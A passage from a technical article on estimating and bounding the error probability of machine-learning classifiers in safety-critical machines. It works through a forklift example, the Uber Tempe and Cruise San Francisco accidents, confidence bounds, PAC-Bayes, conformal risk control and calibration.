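or 0.08% of people. Its measured rate of 0.2% is two and a half times too high. The manufacturer could improve the classifier or buy a scanner that fails only once in 250 encounters. Dong and colleagues expect engineers to try several such combinations before they settle on a practical one. They then compare the requirement for the classifier with an estimate of its actual misclassification probability, and retrain it if it falls short.

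This makes the requirement much easier to test than a target for the whole machine. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,750 encounters without a miss would support an upper bound of 0.08% on the miss rate, but showing directly that the machine meets the injury target would take three million encounters without a serious injury.

The requirement for the classifier is only as well founded as the target at the top of the tree. Dong and colleagues list several principles for choosing this target, such as the French railway law that requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, they suggest using the performance of human divers and people who steer inspection robots remotely as a benchmark. They warn that historical data on this performance may be lacking and urge manufacturers and operators to collect it.

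The requirement should also count only errors that affect safety. If a vehicle has to keep its distance from both oil barrels and gas canisters, confusing one with the other probably matters little, but failing to recognise either could matter a lot.

### Going further back than the misclassification

In an ordinary HAZOP, "misclassification" appears as a cause, with no explanation of where it came from. Some of the same researchers extended the method in 2022 in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues). That paper also uses an underwater vehicle as its example, but it divides the analysis into three levels. The first is the whole system. The second is the life cycle of the learned component, including data collection, labelling and deployment. The third is the inside of the model, such as the layers that extract features from an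 image.

Deviations on the lower two levels cannot cause an accident directly, so Qi and colleagues call them latent hazards. For example, people may mislabel images, which makes the trained model less accurate. To counter this, they suggest checking the labels and setting a minimum reliability for critical objects. The method also adds guide words, including "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered and "incapable" for data that nobody can label. A team that worked through these words would probably find the disputed labels and altered images that make a classifier's error probability hard to measure.

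The life-cycle level seems the more useful addition because it leads to specific checks that a developer can carry out. The advice for the level inside the model is more general, such as using a deeper network when feature extraction is imprecise. Qi and colleagues allow a team to skip this level if it has dealt with all the hazards at higher levels.

The extended method does little to supply the missing probabilities. It connects the levels by matching deviations that share a guide word, which works only if the team has used guide words consistently. Qi and colleagues also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes and effects through conditional probabilities, but they use illustrative numbers and describe its practical use as an open challenge.

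### Tempe, 2018: labels that kept changing

The calculations for the underwater vehicle cover only how it classifies objects. Dong and colleagues leave to future work the arguments for locating objects, detecting them in time and tracking them. An accident in Arizona shows how closely classification and tracking can depend on each other.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman in Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place without a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 miles (71 kilometres) an hour, and its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then labelled her as follows:

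| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
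| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle in a lane, for example, normally had the goal of following that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions. A woman walking across the road therefore appeared in the car's data as a series of new objects that stood still or travelled along the next lane.

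A consistent wrong label might not have saved the pedestrian. When her label stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would follow the left lane, because it assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle. It could have predicted from her movement that she would cross if it had consistently labelled her as a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The changes in label still made matters worse, and an ordinary error rate would not show them. Ten images of her labelled "bicycle" contain as many errors as ten whose labels alternate between "bicycle" and "other", but only the alternating labels make the software lose track of her movement.

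At 1.5 seconds before the impact, Uber's software planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the pedestrian was in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The car still did not brake, because Uber had programmed it to wait for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The car travelled nearly 19 metres during that second. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

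Uber had designed the software to brake at its maximum after the delay only if this would avoid the collision completely. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit her at 39 miles (63 kilometres) an hour. To guard against false alarms, Uber had chosen a design that made late recognition more dangerous. The consequences of a miss can depend on how many false alarms a system produces, even when the miss rate stays the same.

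The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the wrong predictions mattered. When the label first changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was almost 50 metres from the point of collision. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase the braking by 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, so a correct prediction then would probably have let it stop in time. Uber has since revised the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified the pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's claim about its own repair, but it is consistent with the estimate.

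The Volvo's own emergency braking system could still have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo both considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

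The other safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It did not give the misclassification as the probable cause, which makes sense because Uber had to expect such errors from a system still under development. The level of risk therefore depended largely on the safeguards.

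### San Francisco, 2023: a misjudged collision

In the second accident, the software misclassified a collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes what followed. The taxi moved right and braked hard, but still hit her before stopping. The software was designed to then either keep the taxi where it was or pull it over out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. It wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi pulled over with the woman underneath. The taxi moved about 20 feet (6 metres), according to an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

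Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises further errors found by the engineering firm Exponent. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. It also failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb. Correct information on either point might have kept the taxi from moving. Only the collision error has a tested remedy, a software update that Cruise stated would have kept the taxi stationary.

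Cruise did not say in the recall report whether this part of the software used machine learning, but its task was classification. The case shows how a wrong classification can turn a safety measure into a hazard. Pulling over after a minor side collision is sensible because a stationary car in traffic endangers others, but the same manoeuvre causes further injury when a person is under the car.

Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 to 100 million miles. The accident was its first pedestrian injury in a little over five million miles of driving. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles would be about 39% if the true rate were one in 10 million miles, and about 5% if it were one in 100 million. The record therefore fits the more pessimistic end of the range better, although a single accident cannot establish the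 true rate, and people do this calculation only after an accident has happened.

### When two safeguards fail together

The forklift's rating of "remote" assumes that the scanner is no more likely to fail when the classifier has missed somebody. Both accidents give reasons to doubt such assumptions. In Tempe, the Volvo braking system was never available while Uber's software was driving. The operator was not an independent safeguard either. The NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a system because it usually works. In San Francisco, according to the recall report, the problem could arise when a pedestrian was low on the ground. That position may also have made the pedestrian in the accident harder to track.

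A person on the ground could defeat both of the forklift's devices too. The classifier may have learned mostly from images of people standing up, and the scanner's beam may pass above somebody lying on the floor. These are dependent failures, meaning that they occur together more often than their separate rates suggest. The correct calculation is

P(both fail) = P(classifier misses) × P(scanner fails, given that the classifier misses).

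Suppose the scanner fails in 30% of the cases that the classifier misses, instead of 1%. The probability of a serious injury is then

0.002 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter,

which is thirty times the earlier figure. The rating changes from "remote" to "occasional", and the matrix entry from "accept" to "investigate". At 25,000 encounters a year, one forklift would cause about 1.5 serious injuries a year instead of one in twenty years.

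A few unusual encounters can produce the 30%. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a person lying down, the classifier misses 60% of these people, and the scanner misses all of them. Both devices then miss a person lying down in 0.06% of all encounters, which is 30% of the classifier's total miss rate of 0.2%. The scanner can still have an overall failure rate of 1%, so separate tests of the two devices would show nothing unusual. Halving the scanner's failure rate for people standing up would hardly reduce the risk.

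Testing both devices together is better, but the forklift's test included only four misses, too few to estimate precisely how often the scanner fails after a miss. The scanner stopped the vehicle all four times, but a scanner that failed after 30% of misses would still do that 24% of the time. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate after a miss is about 53%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 misses without a scanner failure, which would require about 150,000 encounters at a miss rate of 0.2%.

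If the manufacturer suspects a particular common cause, it can test for that cause directly. A few trials with a dummy on the floor would reveal that the scanner's beam passes above the dummy. If a second beam near the floor then detected 99% of people lying down, the probability of a serious injury would fall back to about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, even though the classifier would still miss just as many people. But direct testing works only for causes that somebody has thought of, and the ordinary test gives little protection against the others.

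## Can testing or learning theory bound the error probability?

The forklift's miss rate of 0.2% is a best estimate from 4 misses in 2,000 encounters, but a cautious risk rating needs an upper bound that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. Statistics and learning theory offer several ways to calculate such a bound. For this test, two standard formulas give 0.46% and 2.9%, a large enough difference to change the rating.

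### What four misses in 2,000 encounters show

Suppose the true miss rate is *p* and the encounters are independent. The chance of four or fewer misses is then

sum over *k* from 0 to 4 of C(2000, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(2000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* encounters out of 2,000. This chance shrinks as *p* grows, and at *p* = 0.46% it reaches 5%. That value is the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. If the classifier really missed more than 0.46% of people, fewer than one test in twenty would turn out this well.

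Many statistics programs instead report a two-sided interval, which here runs from about 0.055% to 0.51%. Four or fewer misses would occur 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.51%, and four or more would occur 2.5% of the time if it were 0.055%. The one-sided bound is more useful because a safety engineer seldom minds if the classifier is better than its test result suggested.

The 95% describes the method. If many manufacturers tested their classifiers and calculated the bound this way, at least 95% of them would get a bound no lower than their classifier's true miss rate. This does not imply a 95% probability that this particular classifier's miss rate is below 0.46%, because that probability also depends on which miss rates were plausible before the test.

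*Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) restates a theorem by Langford showing that the bound holds for any classifier and any distribution of inputs, so nobody has to understand how the network works. But the encounters must be independent draws from the conditions of use, their labels must be correct, and the manufacturer must have chosen the classifier before looking at the test results.

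The last condition is easy to break. Suppose the manufacturer tried 100 versions on the same 2,000 encounters and kept the best, which missed four people, perhaps partly by luck. To be 95% sure that none of the 100 bounds is too low, the engineer can allow each bound a 0.05/100 chance of being too low. This raises the bound for the chosen version from 0.46% to 0.78%.

### A looser formula, a different rating

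Much of learning theory uses a simpler formula, Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true rate ≤ measured rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

For 2,000 encounters and δ = 0.05, the added margin is 0.027, so the upper bound on the miss rate is about 2.9%. A third formula, the Chernoff bound, gives a value between the other two. The following table gives the injury probability for each bound, under the earlier assumptions that the scanner fails independently in 1% of encounters and that one contact in ten causes a serious injury.

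| Value used for the miss rate | Miss rate | Serious injuries per encounter | Rating | Matrix entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 0.2% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | remote | accept |
| Exact binomial bound | 0.46% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | remote | accept |
| Chernoff bound | 0.55% | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | remote | accept |
| Hoeffding bound | 2.9% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | occasional | investigate |

The vehicle and the test data are the same in every row, so the gap between the last row and the others comes entirely from the mathematics. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that each outcome lies between 0 and 1, so it has to cover the most variable case, a classifier that misses half of all people. For such a classifier, the rate measured in a 2,000-encounter test would typically be off by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 points at a true rate of 0.2%. With Hoeffding's inequality, the manufacturer would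 need more than 220,000 encounters at the same measured rate to lower the bound to 0.46%.

The looser bound is still correct, since a true rate below 0.46% is also below 2.9%. But a computer finds the exact bound in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for counted misses. A reviewer who sees "95% upper bound" in a safety report should ask which formula produced it.

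### Bounds computed from the training data

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed feeding such a bound into the hazard analysis. They wanted classifiers to have an explicit error probability, which the makers of conventional car software do not have to estimate. Their bound has the form

true error(*h*) ≤ measured error(*h*) + *f*(*H*, *D*, δ),

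and holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every model *h* in a family *H* at once. *D* is the training data, and *f* is a penalty that usually grows with the complexity of the family. A developer trains a classifier, calculates the bound and returns to training with more data if the bound is too high. Once it is low enough, a safety engineer uses it to calculate the probability of the hazard, after adding other causes of failure such as a broken computer. That probability must not exceed the tolerable hazard rate.

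The last step is the same as in the table above, but the data behind the bound differ. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) distinguishes test-set bounds, which use data that played no part in training, from train-set bounds, which use the same data both to choose the classifier and to judge it.

Using the same data to train and test a network greatly widens the margin, for the same reason that picking the best of 100 versions widened it. Training picks one network out of all those that the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, could describe. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ settings. If the engineer treats each setting as a candidate and applies Hoeffding's inequality, the margin stays above 100% until there are about 11 million training examples. A margin of one percentage point requires about 110 billion.

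Theorists therefore look for ways to avoid counting every setting equally. In the PAC-Bayes approach, the analyst fixes a probability distribution *P* over networks before seeing the data, and training produces a second distribution *Q*. One well-known version holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) + ln(2√*n* / δ)) / *n*.

The left side measures how far apart the two error rates are. KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) measures how far training has moved the distribution, so the penalty is small for a network that ends up close to where it started. Both error rates are averages over networks drawn at random from *Q*, whereas the forklift runs one fixed network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies bounds for trained networks as they are.

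For a long time these bounds were useless for networks of practical size. Theorists call a bound vacuous if it exceeds 100%, since every error rate satisfies it. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) describes a simple network with 100 units whose bound is vacuous even with a million training examples. Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for practical networks in 2017, though these were not yet tight. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledged in 2020 that the best bound they knew was still orders of magnitude away from the measured error. Because it tended to rank networks correctly, they suggested using it to choose between models, but a risk rating requires the error probability itself.

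The bounds have improved since. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with networks of up to 4.2 million weights. The older bounds in its comparison rise above 100% at around 100,000 weights. The new bound stays between 8.8% and 9.4% for deep convolutional networks, the usual type for images. On 10,000 fresh images, the same networks had error rates of 0.8% to 1.0%.

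A bound within a factor of about ten of the true error probability is a real advance for the theory, but that factor spans a row of the risk matrix. The 10,000 MNIST test images give an exact binomial bound of roughly 1.0% to 1.2%, with one-sixth as many images as the training set of 60,000. MNIST images are also easier to classify than images of a warehouse at night.

Even under ideal conditions, the PAC-Bayes formula is looser than the exact bound. If *Q* equals *P*, so that nothing was learned from the data, the forklift's 4 misses in 2,000 would give a PAC-Bayes bound of 0.87%, compared with an exact bound of 0.46%. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) tuned PAC-Bayes bounds and learning algorithms to their task. The resulting bounds were tight enough to compete with the Chernoff bound on test data, but not with the exact binomial bound.

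A manufacturer who likes Kaindl and Kramer's plan can therefore keep the hazard calculation and use an exact test-set bound in it. A train-set bound would make sense where labelled data is too scarce to spare any for testing, but a machine that can break somebody's leg should not go on sale when data is that scarce.

Their training loop needs care with either kind of bound. A classifier that is too error-prone has up to a 5% chance of passing a 95% test by luck. If the manufacturer tests ten such versions on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is up to 40%. Kaindl and Kramer also point out that adding difficult cases to the training data makes its distribution differ from the one in use. They conjecture that engineers could give a classifier different error rates in different surroundings, as they already do for hardware at different temperatures. That would suit the forklift's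 day and night rates if somebody had measured both.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

An assessor usually knows something about a classifier before testing it, such as how carefully the team collected its data. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. The assessor describes it as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible miss rates, and then updates the prior with the test results. For a test without failures, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the resulting confidence that the rate is at most *b*:

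P(rate ≤ *b*, and *n* demands without failure) / P(*n* demands without failure).

A demand is one occasion on which the system has to act, such as one of the forklift's encounters. If the assessor starts from a uniform prior, which treats all miss rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then given the forklift's four misses, there is a 95% probability that its miss rate is below 0.46%. This is almost the same figure as before, but it now describes this particular classifier, and its reliability depends on the prior.

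Few assessors could defend a complete prior. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that even a uniform prior adds unjustified assumptions and can make the result dangerously optimistic. They recommend conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs leads to the worst conclusion.

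Suppose the forklift's assessor is willing to say in advance only that the miss rate has a 60% chance of lying between 0.05% and 0.5%. The other 40% could be anywhere. After the test, the assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most 1%. The worst prior puts the 60% at the point of the range where four misses are least likely. That is 0.05%, where the chance of exactly four misses is 1.5%. It puts the 40% just above 1%, where the claim is false and the chance of four misses is about 0.0013%. The confidence in the claim is then

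0.6 × 0.015 / (0.6 × 0.015 + 0.4 × 0.000013) = 99.9%.

For the stricter claim that the rate is at most 0.5%, the worst prior puts the 40% just above 0.5%, where the chance of four misses is 1.9%. Confidence in the claim then falls from the assessor's initial 60% to 55%. The test is strong evidence against a miss rate of 1%, but under the worst prior it is no evidence against a rate slightly above 0.5%.

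The result depends on how the assessor words the belief. If the assessor had asserted a 60% chance that the miss rate is "at most 0.5%", without a lower limit, the worst prior would put the whole 60% on a rate of exactly zero. A single miss rules out that rate, so the confidence would be zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe the same effect in predictions of failure-free operation. They reject the objection that this is too conservative, because the calculation only shows how little the assessor was prepared to assert. To get a useful answer after a failure, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable and must also accept that it is not perfect.

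Salako and Muhammad calculate how much extra testing a conservative assessor needs. In their example, the claim is that the software has about a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands correctly. The conservative assessor assigns the same probability as the uniform prior to each of three ranges (below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴) but does not specify how that probability is spread within each range.

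| Failures seen | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, conservative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 4 | 23,107 | 123,607 |

When testing produces no failures, the conservative assessor needs ten times as many demands. The extra testing only lets the assessor avoid one unproven assumption about the shape of the prior.

The method still assumes that demands are independent and that the pattern of use stays the same. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues thought that dependence between demands would probably make a negligible difference when failures are rare, though they asked for further study. Salako and Muhammad cite later work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. This is a problem for tests that use the same 40 workers repeatedly, because those demands are unlikely to be independent.

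It is also unclear where the initial beliefs should come from. The 2020 framework derives them from the work done during development, and splits a classifier's error into three parts to show what that work can achieve. The first part is unavoidable, because people label some images differently. The second depends on how good the best network of the chosen design could be, and the third on how far training fell short of that. Good development should bring the last two close to zero. This is a reasonable way to organise the evidence, but there is no accepted procedure for converting a record of careful labelling into "60% confident". Salako and Muhammad note that these beliefs will strongly influence the answer when reliability targets are very demanding.

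### Dividing the inputs into cells

Several of the same researchers then built a model that could supply such beliefs from measurements. It appears in Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, and Dong and colleagues, whose fault tree for the underwater vehicle came up earlier, extended it to larger images. Its starting point is that each labelled image also contains information about similar images. The model has four steps:

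1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same correct label. This relies on an observation about image datasets, that images of different classes always differ by some minimum amount. The analyst estimates this amount from the data and makes the cells smaller.
2. Estimate how often use falls in each cell, by smoothing a set of recorded inputs into a continuous distribution. The recordings need no labels for this.
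3. Estimate the error rate in each cell by generating random inputs inside it and counting how often the classifier departs from the cell's correct label.
4. Multiply each cell's share of use by its error rate, and add up the products.

The misclassification probability is the sum over all cells *i* of *Op*ᵢ × λᵢ, where *Op*ᵢ is the share of use that falls in cell *i* and λᵢ is the error rate there. The forklift's separate miss rates for day and night were an example with two very large cells. If the statistical uncertainty of each estimate is known, the model also combines these uncertainties into an upper bound on the misclassification probability.

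Step 3 needs a correct label for every cell. If a cell contains labelled data, its label comes from that data. If the labels in a cell conflict, the model conservatively sets the cell's error rate to 100%. For an empty cell, the model treats the majority of the classifier's own answers as correct.

Zhao and colleagues tried the model on three sets of artificial points in a square, then on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes:

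| Dataset | Error on test data | Model's estimate | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 3.65% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.44% | none |

For the sparse points, the model gives, with 97.5% confidence, an error probability below 0.83%, but the classifier got 8% of the test points wrong. The paper attributes the low figures to the robustness of these classifiers, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change their answers. The sparsity of the data probably deserves more weight as an explanation, because it leaves many cells empty. If a classifier is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong answer wins the vote there and it appears to make no errors. The upper bound would not reveal this, because it covers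 only the scatter of the estimates and assumes the labels are correct.

For the photographs, by contrast, the estimate is almost three times the test error, because the classifier often gave different answers for slightly altered images. Which figure is closer to the error rate in use depends on whether real images vary as the generated ones do. The model assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, so the variations resemble random noise in the pixels, whereas a forklift's camera is more likely to encounter dust, glare and shadows.

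Images also have too many pixels to be divided into cells this way. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and splitting the brightness of each into just two ranges would produce about 10²³⁶ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each image into 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and defined the cells on those numbers. They examined only the most heavily used cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At 0.43 seconds per cell for MNIST and 6.74 for CIFAR-10, this takes about 20 and 43 hours of continuous computation, respectively. They left out the uncertainty of the individual estimates, so they give no upper bound for the image datasets.

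Dong and colleagues restored the upper bound by examining a random sample of small regions around recorded images, weighted by how often inputs fall in each region during use. The bound tightens as the sample grows, but it accounts only for sampling uncertainty and assumes the rest is negligible. They applied this version to the underwater vehicle's object detector and to a real ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of traffic sign.

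When Dong and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 classifier on deliberately altered images to make it more robust, its error on ordinary test images rose from 8.5% to 16.3%, but the cell-based estimate of its misclassification probability fell. A manufacturer would therefore keep the original classifier if it relied on the test error, but switch to the retrained one if it relied on the cell-based estimate. For the ground vehicle, the same kind of retraining cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to nearly 0.81, and the researchers concluded that a loss that large can make a system less reliable overall.

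They list four unsolved problems for images: how to learn the distribution of use from relatively little data, how to label cells that no person has labelled, how inputs are distributed within a cell, and how to sample regions efficiently and without bias. They also admit that the independence they assume between the cells' estimates is hard to justify. Even so, they doubt that any other reliability model for machine learning achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. The exact binomial bound seems to be a counterexample. It needs no cells, no compression and no assumption about pixel noise, although it needs a few thousand labelled encounters from the place of use. The cell model is more useful for its second step, since a new customer can easily record unlabelled images and the manufacturer can use them to see which conditions the old test covered poorly.

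### Adjusting the threshold to meet a target

The methods so far take the classifier's settings as given. Conformal risk control starts from a target and adjusts the settings to meet it. The engineer chooses a loss that has a maximum value *B* and does not increase as the classifier becomes more cautious. For the forklift, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, and lowering the score at which the classifier reports a person makes it more cautious. The engineer then picks the least cautious setting for which

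(*n* × average loss on the test data + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target.

With 2,000 encounters, this becomes (misses + 1)/2,001 ≤ target. The forklift's classifier misses 4 people at its present threshold, which gives 0.25%. To meet a target of 0.2%, the engineer has to lower the threshold until the classifier misses at most 3 of the recorded people, and accept the extra false alarms.

The guarantee follows from ranking the scores. Suppose the threshold is the fourth-lowest score among the 2,000 recorded people, so that three fall below it. The classifier will miss the next person only if that person's score is among the four lowest of all 2,001. If that score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the chance of this is 4/2,001, just under 0.2%.

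That condition, called exchangeability, requires that shuffling the old and new encounters together not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, but a move to a warehouse with more night work breaks it because the new encounters will tend to have lower scores than the recorded ones. The calculation will still produce a threshold, but the guarantee will no longer apply.

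The guarantee also holds only on average over all the tests that the manufacturer might have run, not for the threshold from this particular test. In about 43% of such tests, the chosen threshold would have a true miss rate above 0.2%, and in 5% the rate would be above 0.39%. The manufacturer installs the same threshold in every forklift it sells, so a threshold with a high miss rate would affect all of them.

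Conformal risk control needs less data because its guarantee is weaker. To meet the fault tree's 0.08% limit, an upper confidence bound requires 3,750 encounters without a miss, while conformal risk control requires 1,249. With fewer than 1,249 encounters, the only setting conformal risk control allows is one that makes the forklift brake for everything.

The average miss rate can meet the target even when the rate for some people does not. Suppose the adjusted classifier misses 0.1% of people by day and 2% by night, and 5% of encounters happen at night. The overall rate is just under the 0.2% target, but the rate for the night shift is ten times the target. The engineer could set a separate threshold for the night, but that requires at least 499 night encounters without a miss, and the test had only 100.

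### What the bounds leave out

All of these methods rely on recorded data and its labels, so none of them solves the earlier problems of unrecorded conditions (such as the cold store), inputs that an attacker has altered, or wrong labels.

A bound on the classifier's error probability also does not cover the rest of the forklift's fault tree, including the doubtful assumption that the classifier and the scanner fail independently. The engineer can avoid that assumption by looking at the machine as a whole. In 2,000 encounters the forklift touched nobody, so the 95% upper bound on the probability of a contact is 0.15%. With one contact in ten causing a serious injury, the bound on the injury probability is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. This bound falls in the "probable" row, two rows above "remote", where the matrix entry is "reduce".

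## Can the system recognise its own likely errors while it runs?

If the forklift's speed were based on a bound on the average miss rate, it would drive equally fast by day, when its classifier missed 0.1% of people in the test, and at night, when it missed 2%. It would be safer, and still fast most of the time, if it slowed down only when an error was likely. To make it do this, an engineer needs to estimate the chance that the classifier is wrong about the current image, which can differ greatly from its error rate over all use.

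The chance that a classifier is wrong about an image is its error rate among images with the same observable sign, such as poor light or a low confidence score. The chance has to refer to a group because a frozen classifier is either right or wrong about any single image. A sign is useful if the error rate differs a lot between groups and somebody has measured it in each.

### What a confidence score means

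The cheapest sign is a number that the classifier already produces. A network computes a raw score *z* for each class and usually converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / sum over all classes *j* of exp(*z*ⱼ).

The softmax formula converts raw scores of 4 for "no person" and 1 for "person" into 95% confidence in "no person". The formula doesn't take into account how often the network is right, so 95% may not be the probability that "no person" is correct.

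A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. If it gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and 900 are correct, it is overconfident by 5 percentage points. If it gives another 1,000 answers with 70% confidence and 720 are correct, it is underconfident by 2 points on those. The average gap, here 3.5 points, is called the expected calibration error.

Developers can reduce the gap after training. In temperature scaling, they divide all raw scores by a constant, which they choose using labelled images held out from training. Dividing the scores above by 2 lowers the confidence from 95% to 82% without changing the answer.

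A calibrated confidence score does not necessarily help identify errors. A classifier that is right 99.8% of the time and reports 99.8% confidence for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its score cannot separate errors from correct classifications. Small gaps between confidence and accuracy also matter a great deal in safety work. If a classifier reports 99.9% confidence and is right 99% of the time, the gap is less than one percentage point, but errors are ten times as frequent as the score implies.

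Calibration often fails under distribution shift. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Ovadia and colleagues in which calibration got worse even where accuracy partly held up, so a manufacturer who checked only accuracy at a new site could miss the problem. In an extreme test in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), networks trained on photographs had calibration errors above 55 points when classifying sketches. The paper's method often cut the error to below 15 points, which is still far too much for a risk matrix whose rows differ by factors of ten.

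*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studies 420 models trained on eight tasks, with realistic shifts such as a different mammography scanner or a different stain on tissue samples. The best remedy for single models was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration images, about one for every ten. This improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on familiar images. Averaging several models and starting from a large pretrained model also helped. These remedies do not let a manufacturer determine how large the remaining error will be in a particular warehouse.

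### Error rates for different situations

An uncertainty wrapper leaves the classifier's own confidence aside. Kläs and Sembach, who introduced the method in 2019, consider three reasons for an error: the limits of the model itself, poor input such as an image taken through a dirty lens, and use outside the intended scope. The wrapper treats the classifier as a black box and works as follows:

1. Developers list factors that the machine can observe, such as rain, darkness and distance.
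2. An algorithm uses recorded data to build a decision tree, a series of simple questions that sorts images into groups with different error rates.
3. Developers count the errors in each group on fresh data that represents real use, and calculate an upper confidence bound for each group.
4. In operation, the wrapper finds the group for the current image and reports its bound. A separate check, for example of the GPS position, covers use outside the intended scope.

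Fraunhofer IESE (2022), the German research institute where the method originated, gives an example from pedestrian detection. The wrapper receives data such as rain, sun angle and distance, and reports an error probability below 4% at 99.99% confidence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes using hazard analysis and fault trees to find the operating conditions that matter.

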